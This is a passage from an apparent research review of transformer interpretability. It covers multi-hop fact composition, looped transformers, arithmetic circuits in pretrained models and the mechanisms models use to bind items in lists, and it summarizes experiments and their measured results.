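The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. According to the Coverage Principle, if a learner generalizes only through such swaps, the training data do not determine its answers outside the coverage. This follows from the definitions, so experiments are needed to show whether transformers learn this way.

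Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the later version of the same work, trained transformers on two-hop tasks of this form:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Here f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables and f₁'s output is the bridge. With 50 possible tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance. No learner could have done better, because the missing table entries were random. Inside the coverage, inputs with evidence from more shared contexts became correct much sooner, while those with the least evidence still lagged late in a run of 50,000 epochs. The internal values of equivalent fragments also clustered more tightly when there was more evidence.

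Some questions use one piece of input twice. "How old was the performer of *Imagine* when it came out?" needs the song once to identify Lennon, the bridge, and again to find the year. Replacing "the performer of *Imagine*" with "Sean's father" would therefore remove information needed for the answer. On such tasks, the transformers stored separate versions of the same bridge, depending on the repeated input. They did not generalize fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 epochs but still had no single shared version of the bridge. A method that finds the bridge in ordinary two-hop questions could therefore miss it here, even though the number of hops is the same.

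Swapping equivalent fragments is one of three routes to generalization that Chang and colleagues distinguish:

- Structure-based generalization uses these swaps and cannot go beyond the coverage.
- Property-based generalization uses a general property of an operation. If order doesn't matter in addition, for example, 3 + 5 also gives the answer to 5 + 3.
- Shared-operator generalization uses the same computation at different steps, so a fact learned in one position also works in another.

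The random tables in their experiments rule out the last two, but real facts leave them open because Lennon's marriage is the same fact at either hop. A network with one lookup mechanism for both hops could use isolated facts at either one.

### The price of another hop

The theory also predicts how much training data a network needs before it can answer every new two-hop question built from familiar parts. If n is the number of possible tokens, the number of training examples N must grow roughly as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

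N ∝ nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent c is 2 if the learner needs one shared context as evidence, 2.25 if it needs two, and approaches 2.5 as the number needed, k, rises. Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26 for two-hop tasks and 2.58 for three-hop tasks. Doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data for two hops and 6 times as much for three.

Larger models did not lower the two-hop exponent, which was 2.13 at 68 million parameters and 2.28 at 1.5 billion. The exponent describes only how fast the requirement grows, so larger models could still reduce it by a fixed percentage. But the result suggests that extra parameters cannot replace the missing combinations.

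Writing out the intermediate steps helped much more, cutting the three-hop exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. The five-hop exponent was almost the same, at 1.80, because each written step turns the next one into a single lookup. Tasks that use an input twice were still hard even with written steps.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of hops from two to four. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. A standard transformer thus handles longer chains mainly by extending the computation through more layers, because each new hop needs layers that come after those used for the previous hop and that contain the relevant facts.

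### What a model must see during training

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary English. They trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a friend and an enemy. The initial training included single facts about everyone, but it included two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born, only for an exposed group and not for a held-out group. They then trained the models further on questions about some of the exposed people and tested them on the others.

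| Added to the initial training for exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as structured records | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave out the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

In the first row, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions about both groups, so they had learned the facts they needed. Naming the bridge did not help by itself, presumably because the model then never had to find it internally. Three-hop accuracy was 1–2% in every condition, even for people whose two-hop questions the model usually answered correctly. Without the added two-hop material, a model with 774 million parameters did no better on held-out people than one with 124 million.

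Karmim and colleagues conclude that models need to see people in two-hop contexts during initial training before they can combine facts about them. But everyone in the held-out group had friends and enemies only within that group, so both hops always used isolated facts. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that isolated facts can work as a first hop.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a way around this requirement, at least for made-up facts. They also showed the model each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This shifted the entity and relation one position later, putting the relation where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. With 200 entities and 20 relations, a standard transformer eventually answered all the test questions built from isolated facts, which had not appeared in any two-hop training questions.

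Three variations by Venuto and Venuto showed what this result depended on. When only isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network failed on them, so it apparently needed the combined facts to link the format to two-hop questions. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the improvement was partial. When all two-hop questions were removed from training, the network could not combine any facts. On the larger task with 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% in the time allowed.

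The gap is therefore not an absolute limit of the standard design. However, these results concern only accuracy. The proposed explanation is that the shared format lets isolated facts use the existing second lookup, which still needs to be tested directly inside the network.

Another training method can produce correct answers by a different mechanism. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that training on single facts does not make Lennon as an output match Lennon as an input. They added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Lennon → Lennon". In simple tasks, networks could then answer two-hop questions without having trained on any.

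*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simplified transformer. Without the identity examples, the network learns every individual fact but fails on two-hop questions. With them, it answers those questions perfectly, because its internal value for the first entity comes to resemble its value for the bridge. It then treats *Imagine* much like Lennon and maps it to Ono without a separate middle step. This would be harder if *Imagine* also led to a producer, a label and a year. In Venuto and Venuto's task, which has 20 relations that can occur at either hop, accuracy was zero when training included identity examples but no two-hop questions.

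### Running the same layers again

A more direct way to make facts available at both hops is to change the architecture. A recurrent-depth, or looped, transformer runs the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. A fact about Lennon in layer 2 is then available again on the next pass, after the network has found Lennon. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard eight-layer transformer with one that makes two passes through four layers:

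| First hop | Second hop | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined fact | Combined fact | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated fact | Combined fact | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Combined fact | Isolated fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated fact | Isolated fact | Near chance | 84% |

On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the looped model scored 79% when only the second hop was isolated and 66% when both hops were.

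The looped network's internal values suggest that this is real reuse. At the start of the second pass, its values for the bridge entity and its values for the same entity in an ordinary input had a similarity of 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the standard network, the similarity at that depth was about 0. The second pass can therefore treat the bridge as if it had been in the question.

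Sharing layers does not guarantee this outcome. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers with shared layers and tracked whether the bridge was readable when the network answered correctly. One network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge became readable in questions about isolated facts, but the network did not use it reliably until about a million steps into training.

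They then trained the network on two-hop questions that used the isolated facts in either position. Within 300,000 steps, the network answered through the bridge in the same way, so the general circuit did not require the long delay of grokking. When the isolated facts appeared only as the second hop, accuracy still made the late jump that defines grokking, but the correct bridge was not readable in the network's middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking.

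The logit lens could have missed a bridge in an unusual form, a problem Chang and colleagues warn about. But the networks also differed in a second test, in which He and colleagues trained them further on 2,000 new facts. Networks with the general circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first hop, while the fake-grokked network could not combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network has learned a general way to combine facts.

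Even the general circuit failed when the second step needed a new fact. The network found the right bridge but could not complete the lookup without another long period of training or many more examples. Looped models did succeed on isolated facts, but those facts were in the training data from the beginning, so the networks had a long time to integrate them. Anyone who verifies the circuit on old facts would have to check it again after adding new ones, particularly facts used in the second step.

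### Long chains that forget their beginning

If a looped network reuses its lookup, more passes should let it follow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer looped transformers on gradually longer chains, adding another hop only when accuracy reached 95%. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but then reached 19 hops with few more. We would expect this if the hard part was learning a reusable step.

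They also tested chains longer than any in training. With the usual number of passes, the models did poorly, but extra passes often helped. A model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 hops could handle 19 hops. Beyond a certain number of passes, however, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrank, and accuracy could fall. Results also varied considerably between runs when the researchers set the starting parameters in a standard way.

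An earlier version of this experiment had seemed far more successful, with models trained on chains of up to 40 hops still doing well at 80. To see how the models did this, Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop question and replaced internal values, one at a time, with values from another 60-hop question. The replacements that had large effects on the answer were mostly at the last few relations. The model was guessing the answer from the end of the chain and largely ignoring the rest.

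This worked because different paths through the facts kept merging. For example, the capital of the country where a Beatle was born is London for all four Beatles, so a model can answer without identifying which Beatle the chain has reached. After many such merges, the last few relations almost determine the answer. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making every relation one-to-one, so that different entities never lead to the same one. The 19-hop result comes from this corrected task.

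How a network handles longer chains should therefore depend on whether it can run its lookup again and whether the early steps still affect the answer. If both are true, the network may reuse the lookup. If the early steps hardly matter, a shortcut is enough, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything better. If they do matter but the network cannot repeat the lookup, it should fail.

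Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, varied the second condition directly. They studied CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in latent steps, which are internal values the model produces between the question and the answer instead of written text. During training, the model also learns to write out the steps, and its internal state before a direct answer has to match its state after written reasoning. The task was a chain of arithmetic in which each new result depends on the previous one:

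new result = previous result × next input + 1, modulo 50

With two hops, the researchers could read the one intermediate result from the latent steps. When they corrupted an early input, patching in the correct values near the start of the latent steps could restore accuracy completely. With three hops, the model formed both intermediate results. With four to 31 hops, the researchers could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results.

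A shortage of latent steps doesn't explain the change, since the model had six and a four-hop problem has three intermediate results. On 31-hop problems, neither allowing up to 20 latent steps nor using a larger network produced a fuller chain.

Arithmetic modulo 50 is a better explanation, because many of its steps turn different previous results into the same new one. For example, if the next input is 10, previous results of 22 and 27 both lead to 21, and only five new results are possible. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and cause some of this merging. The chance that four inputs in a row cause none is only about 3%, so the model rarely needs full information about the early steps.

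When Liang and Pan instead used 41, which is prime, no step merged results. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Without the shortcut, the model mostly failed instead of switching to working through every step. They found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could set how many of the steps merged results.

An intermediate result that researchers cannot read may still be present in another form. In the longer problems modulo 50, patching showed that some information from early inputs reached the latent steps, though later inputs usually had stronger effects. Still, a monitor that reads the model's intermediate results would work on three-hop problems but miss most of the chain on longer ones. When steps merge, the model can still answer correctly, so checking its answers would not reveal the change. A test of step-by-step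 reasoning should therefore use chains in which every step affects the answer.

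## Addition in pretrained language models as the numbers get longer

The small transformers that learned to add or to follow chains of facts were trained on little else. A pretrained language model learns to add as a side effect of predicting ordinary text, which doesn't require it to use the same method for numbers of every length. Two studies of Gemma-2-2b compare the circuits it uses to add short and long numbers.

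### Circuits for 64 kinds of sum

In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues compared circuits across 64 classes of sums, covering every pair of lengths from one to eight digits. They define an algorithmic phase transition as a pair of tasks whose circuits are at least a chosen distance ε apart:

distance(circuit for task A, circuit for task B) ≥ ε

A transition in this sense can be gradual. If the circuit changed slightly with each extra digit, the circuits for the shortest and longest sums could still differ by more than ε.

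To find the circuits, they gave the model two solved examples and a new problem, such as 43 + 90, and patched each attention head's output from that problem into another with the same digit counts. A head's score is how much this changes the probability of the first problem's answer, averaged over 1,000 pairs of problems per class. Two classes have similar circuits if the same heads score highly in both.

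The model's accuracy had already suggested three groups of sums, and the head scores clustered in much the same way:

| Group | Example | Where the most important heads were |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers have the same length | 4 digits + 4 digits | Mostly layers 14–17, with some in the middle layers |
| One number has a single digit | 8 digits + 1 digit | Some early layers and some later ones |
| All other sums | 6 digits + 3 digits | Throughout the model |

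The circuit for adding two single-digit numbers differed from all the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that it retrieves memorized answers and that the circuits for adding longer numbers use it, but they did not test either idea.

The paper's main example is that Gemma adds four-digit numbers differently from eight-digit ones. Yet both cases involve numbers of equal length, a group whose circuits the paper describes as broadly similar. The results show more clearly that the circuit depends on the relative lengths of the two numbers. In 4312 + 58, the model has to pair the 2 with the 8, although the 2 is the fourth digit of its number and the 8 is the second. It might need different heads to find the right digits even if it then adds each column in the same way.

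### How many families of circuits?

In 2025, Sun repeated the comparison with soft circuits, which score every connection in the model, including those of the MLP blocks. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, there were about five families:

- Both numbers have the same length.
- Their lengths differ by one digit.
- The first number is longer.
- The second number is longer.
- The second number has a single digit.

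At a threshold of 0.4 there is a single family, which starts to split as the threshold rises. Between 0.5 and 0.53, sums with a longer first number separate from those with a longer second number, and 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Near 1, every class is its own family. The count of five families is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the grouping is less arbitrary because a plot that used no threshold showed the same clusters.

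Gemma was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun argues that a model that had learned a + b = b + a would use the same circuit for both orders and do equally well on them. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring classes, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly. Sun takes this as a sign that the model reuses its components, with each extra digit adding another chance of error. For two of the families, he fitted this formula, where x is the number of digits and a, b and c are adjustable:

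accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(ax)

The formula accounts for over 99% of the variation. But if errors simply compounded, b would be 0 and c would be −1. Because all three values are adjustable and each case has only eight classes to fit, many other smooth declines would fit just as well, so the close fit is weak evidence of reuse.

### Logic, sports and written reasoning

Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. When "not" is the only operator, parentheses don't change the value of an expression, so "not True" and "not (True)" are both false. But the model used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses. Adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40% and tended to change its answers.

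When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. "Not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Here, too, phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without parentheses, but its accuracy stayed fairly stable. Sun considers the difference in circuits desirable in this case because the two versions require different orders of evaluation.

Predicting errors from a difference between circuits therefore also requires knowing whether the two versions of the task should share a procedure. This is easy to tell for logic and addition but much harder for open-ended work.

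In a third test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as one in which a footballer scores a touchdown. Sun divided the questions into five random parts and compared the models' circuits across the parts. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, accuracy rose and the circuits became significantly more alike. Sun suggests that written reasoning breaks a task into simpler steps that can use the same components.

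But random parts of one dataset should be about equally difficult. As Sun acknowledges, this comparison mainly measures how much the estimated circuit varies between samples. Written reasoning also gives the method many more tokens to measure, which could make its estimates more consistent even if the mechanism did not change.

### Do unstable circuits cause errors?

Sun suggests that unstable circuits may cause Gemma's errors in addition, but the evidence is a correlation. Training data could explain both the instability and the errors. Bie and colleagues note that people commonly write the longer number first, so Gemma may have had more practice with sums in that order. This could make the model more accurate on those sums and lead it to use a different circuit for them.

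The fall in accuracy can also affect the measurement, which could explain some of the apparent change between short and long sums. The 2024 study scored each head by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that this kind of scoring finds the circuit that would produce the right answer. When a model is usually wrong, it may be using a different circuit.

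Both studies scored the components separately for each class, and neither tested whether the circuit for short sums also works on long ones. Sun's 2025 scores are also approximate, because they estimate the effect of changing each connection without changing it.

Researchers could test the causal claim by making the circuits more stable and checking whether errors fall. Sun proposed training a model to use more consistent circuits, but did not try it.

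### A collection of heuristics

The 2024 study left out the MLP blocks on the view that attention heads carry out algorithms while MLP blocks mainly retrieve facts. Evidence from other models suggests that the study therefore missed most of the calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems where each number and the answer fit in one token. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produced the answer.

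Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. About 91% of these neurons followed a recognizable rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together these neurons can give 158 the highest score, even though no single rule picks it out.

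Ablating all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved most of them because other heuristics supported the same answers. Ablating neurons from several heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more.

Nikankin and colleagues found that when the model got a problem wrong, it had more matching neurons on average than when it got one right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. They had expected the model to fail where it had too few matching heuristics.

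The mix of heuristics can differ even between two sums of the same length. If Gemma works similarly, its circuits would differ between short and long sums partly because different heuristics apply, since a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an eight-digit sum. An apparent switch between algorithms could then be a change in which heuristics are active.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models in general combine parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. If so, a model may answer correctly because unreliable mechanisms happen to agree, or incorrectly because they outweigh a sound one.

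The heuristics also don't seem to have replaced an earlier method, unlike the angle method, which replaces memorization in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, when it could already do arithmetic well, to step 143,000. At every stage, ablating 25 matching heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and the model gradually built up its final set of heuristics. An earlier method could still have disappeared before step 23,000.

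### Numbers on circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models represent each number from 0 to 99 by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They then appear to add two numbers by adding their angles on these circles, much like the small transformers that learned modular addition.

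For 37 + 48, the circle that repeats every 10 gives a final digit of 5, because 7 + 8 = 15. The circle that repeats every 100 puts the total near 85. Neither circle has to be precise, because few numbers near 85 end in 5. The circles that repeat every 2 and 5 provide further checks.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' positions on the line and the four circles to the end of the prompt. The MLP blocks in layers 14–18 combine these into the sum's position, and later blocks turn that into an answer. To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal value with one rebuilt from the line and circles alone. The rebuilt value had 86% of the effect of patching in the original.

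They could not isolate how the MLP blocks combine the angles. Their account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than it fits the other two models, and they accept that a model may use several methods at once.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers fits both, because it acts as a heuristic and its response follows a circle that repeats every 2. The accounts differ on whether such neurons together carry out one algorithm. Which circles a model develops seems to depend on how numbers are written. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a model trained on six-digit addition in base 10 developed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 15 developed patterns that repeat every 3, 5 and 15.

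GPT-J may also represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones, since the main direction along which its representations of numbers vary breaks sharply at 100.

But neither study covers longer numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer can represent any number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma-2-9B's splits numbers into individual digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark say a model that uses single-digit tokens must need further algorithms to combine the digits. We therefore can't assume that either account explains how Gemma-2-2b adds eight-digit numbers.

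### From August to February

Calculations with months and weekdays test whether a model reuses addition for a different task. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent the months in one circle and the weekdays in another. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by moving halfway round the first circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

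Feucht and colleagues found the part of the model's internal values that carries the sum and copied it between tasks. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Although 3 and 15 both correspond to March, values copied from month questions with those sums produced different numbers in addition problems, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month.

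The sums for all four tasks depend heavily on the same 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons). Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on problems where both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons that matter more for larger numbers, so this shared mechanism may need more neurons as the numbers grow.

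This is strong evidence of extension. In the small transformer that learned to add variables, a lookup came before the adder, while here a conversion comes after it. Either new step can fail even when the adder works. On questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the sum into an addition problem gave the correct total in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then chosen the wrong month.

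The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the conversion works. It also examines only the finished model, so it cannot show whether addition developed first.

### The same sum in words

De Varda and colleagues tested whether shared components can predict success when only the format changes. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in words. In each format, they estimated which 1% of MLP neurons mattered most for producing the model's answers, whether or not they were correct.

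| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlaps, measured by the Jaccard index, are small but well above the 0.005 expected from two random selections of this size. Models with more overlap did better in English and Spanish. The trend for Italian was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

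Because stronger models might have both higher accuracy and more overlap, De Varda and colleagues also compared problems within each model. When a model made little use of the circuit for digits on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. Greater use made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one. Patching the circuit directly gave a similar result, and the effect of patching correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language.

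Low use of a verified circuit could therefore be a warning that a model is outside the conditions where researchers tested it. High use is a much weaker sign that the model is right, because the circuit may receive bad inputs or another part of the model may override it. A simpler measure, how uncertain the model is about its next token, predicted errors about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues compared the two measures only in Llama-3.1-8B, where combining them worked best.

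The reference circuit must also come from problems the model solves. When the researchers built it from sums that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong in digits, it no longer predicted whether the model would solve sums written in words. They expect the method to work wherever a model handles one version of a task better than another. That could include short and long sums, but they tested only changes of format.

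*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) points to a similar division between shared and specialized parts. The most important neurons were often the same whether the arithmetic was written as symbols, code or word problems, while less important ones were more specific to one format. Two formats can therefore share a core mechanism even when their full circuits overlap little.

### Long addition in frontier models

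Gemma-2-2b, a small model from 2024, makes errors on eight-digit sums, but current models can add much longer numbers. Bie and colleagues tested larger models from 2025 on numbers of up to 100 digits and found a different pattern of errors. Besides making mistakes with borderline carries, these models often misaligned the numbers, as if one had extra zeros at the end. Together, the two kinds of error account for 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

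GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. A longer number can therefore be easier than a slightly shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from copying the result incorrectly.

The number of carries is not a simple measure of difficulty either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer, but did not fall steadily as chains of carries got longer. Accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on a set of problems with long chains. Some of these constructed problems were easier than more varied ones with shorter chains, so a test made only of long chains could overstate how well a model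 adds.

Writing out a sum changes what the model has to do internally, because if it records each column and carry, it can reuse the same small calculation however long the numbers are. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its built-in reasoning mode off. On 35-digit sums, the model scored 26% when it answered directly, 14% with ordinary written reasoning, and 39% when the prompt set out a procedure for each column. The other models tested almost never benefited from the procedure.

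Newer frontier models are much better at arithmetic. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication problems, the last with two nine-digit numbers, and repeated each problem five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Long multiplication includes adding many intermediate results, so models that can do it reliably should have little trouble with the eight-digit sums that Gemma-2-2b fails at.

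## Longer lists and deeper problems in pretrained language models

A longer sum gives a model more digits to track and more steps to carry out. Other tasks separate these two difficulties. A list can grow while the question still takes one lookup, or a question can take more lookups while the text stays short. Researchers have studied the internal mechanisms of pretrained models in both situations.

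### Remembering what goes with what

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect pie with Ann rather than Pete. This is called binding. According to a review in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), researchers first proposed that a model gives the items in a group a shared label, and later suggested that the label reflects the group's place in the list.

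In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger argue that models use three mechanisms at once:

- The positional mechanism works out that "pie" is in the second clause and takes the name from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism searches for the clause that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because attention in these models only reaches backwards. In "Ann loves pie", the position of "Ann" can't take in information about pie, which comes later, so a search for a name labelled "pie" would find nothing. Instead, the model stores a pointer to Ann at the position of "pie", which can take in information about Ann. When a question mentions pie, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to Ann. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the lexical mechanism can find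 the answer because "pie" comes after "Ann" in the clause.

### One patch, three possible answers

All three mechanisms produce the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another to test whether this has the predicted effect.

The first prompt lists four pairs: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, and the answer is tea. The second prompt rearranges them: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves, and the answer is pie. The researchers copied the value at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

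| What the copied value tells the model | What it finds in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the second pair (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Look for Ann (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Follow the pointer to pie (reflexive) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing that changes the answer | Tim loves tea | tea |

The patch could also have produced "pie" by carrying over the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next one. So the value at the earlier layer was a pointer, and the first prompt contained nothing for it to refer to.

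### From three groups to twenty

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks had similar structures but different content, such as which object is in which box or who played which instrument. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten.

Earlier studies had found that position could explain models' answers when there were two or three groups. With 20 groups, position was still almost the only factor determining the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's behaviour. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the position indicated by the patch, so the positional signal had become less precise but was still present.

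The other two mechanisms contributed more in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last. Both contributed when the answer came between two other items.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models on every list length from 3 to 20 groups, and the positional mechanism's influence in the middle of the list declined gradually as the list grew. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal values was also worse at telling middle positions apart in longer lists. This is mixing in this report's sense. A developer who tested retrieval on only three pairs would mostly have tested the positional mechanism, which has little influence in the middle of a list of twenty.

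To test whether three mechanisms were enough to explain the answers, the researchers wrote a formula for the score of each candidate. Suppose a patch makes the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups P, L and R. The candidate in group i then gets:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = L] + w_ref × [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width, σ, depends on where P is in the list. Each term in square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group. The positional mechanism therefore spreads its support over neighbouring groups, while the other two each support a single group.

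When fitted to Gemma-2-2b on the music task, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. The 95% agreement that the paper reports refers to this similarity, not to accuracy. An account in which position picks out exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Replacing only the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered the score to 0.85.

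The formula describes runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms point to different items. When they made the positional mechanism and one of the other two point to the same item, Gemma-2-2b consistently chose it. So a blurred position need not cause an error as long as another mechanism still works. When they removed the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the model relied on position instead and often chose a neighbouring group.

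### More items or more text?

Lists with more groups are also longer texts, so either the number of groups or the length could have changed the mixture of mechanisms. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list, using filler sentences that contained nothing to remember, such as "this is a known fact". The mixture stayed close to what it had been without padding, so the number of groups explained most of the change.

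In a second test on Gemma-2-2b, the researchers used much longer filler, with up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups. The mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the model had almost no usable positional information about the groups in the first half of the list, except the first one. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

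### The mixture depends on the architecture

All nine of those models use RoPE (rotary position embedding) in every layer to encode token positions for attention. Many newer models vary the method between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 models, 13 of the older kind and 9 of the newer, again with 20 groups.

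Position was the largest of the three mechanisms in all 13 older models. In each of the 9 newer models, the largest was either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. Among answers that matched one of the three, position explained 65% of those in Qwen2.5-72B but 22% of those in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that shared the same training settings. In one, half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and the other half could attend to the whole text but had no explicit position information. Its ratio of positional to other retrieval was about half that of the standard model. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens while keeping RoPE in every layer did not have this effect.

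The newer design was much better at some kinds of retrieval and worse at others. When the models had to return several values stored under one key, it scored 80.8% and the standard model scored 35.0%. When they had to pick one key from four similar ones that shared two of their four words, it scored 57.4% and the standard model scored 84.6%. We would expect this from a model that searches by content, but with only three models, the architecture might affect the scores in other ways. A finding about which mechanism handles long lists may therefore not hold for a different architecture, even on the same task.

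### Two facts on one word

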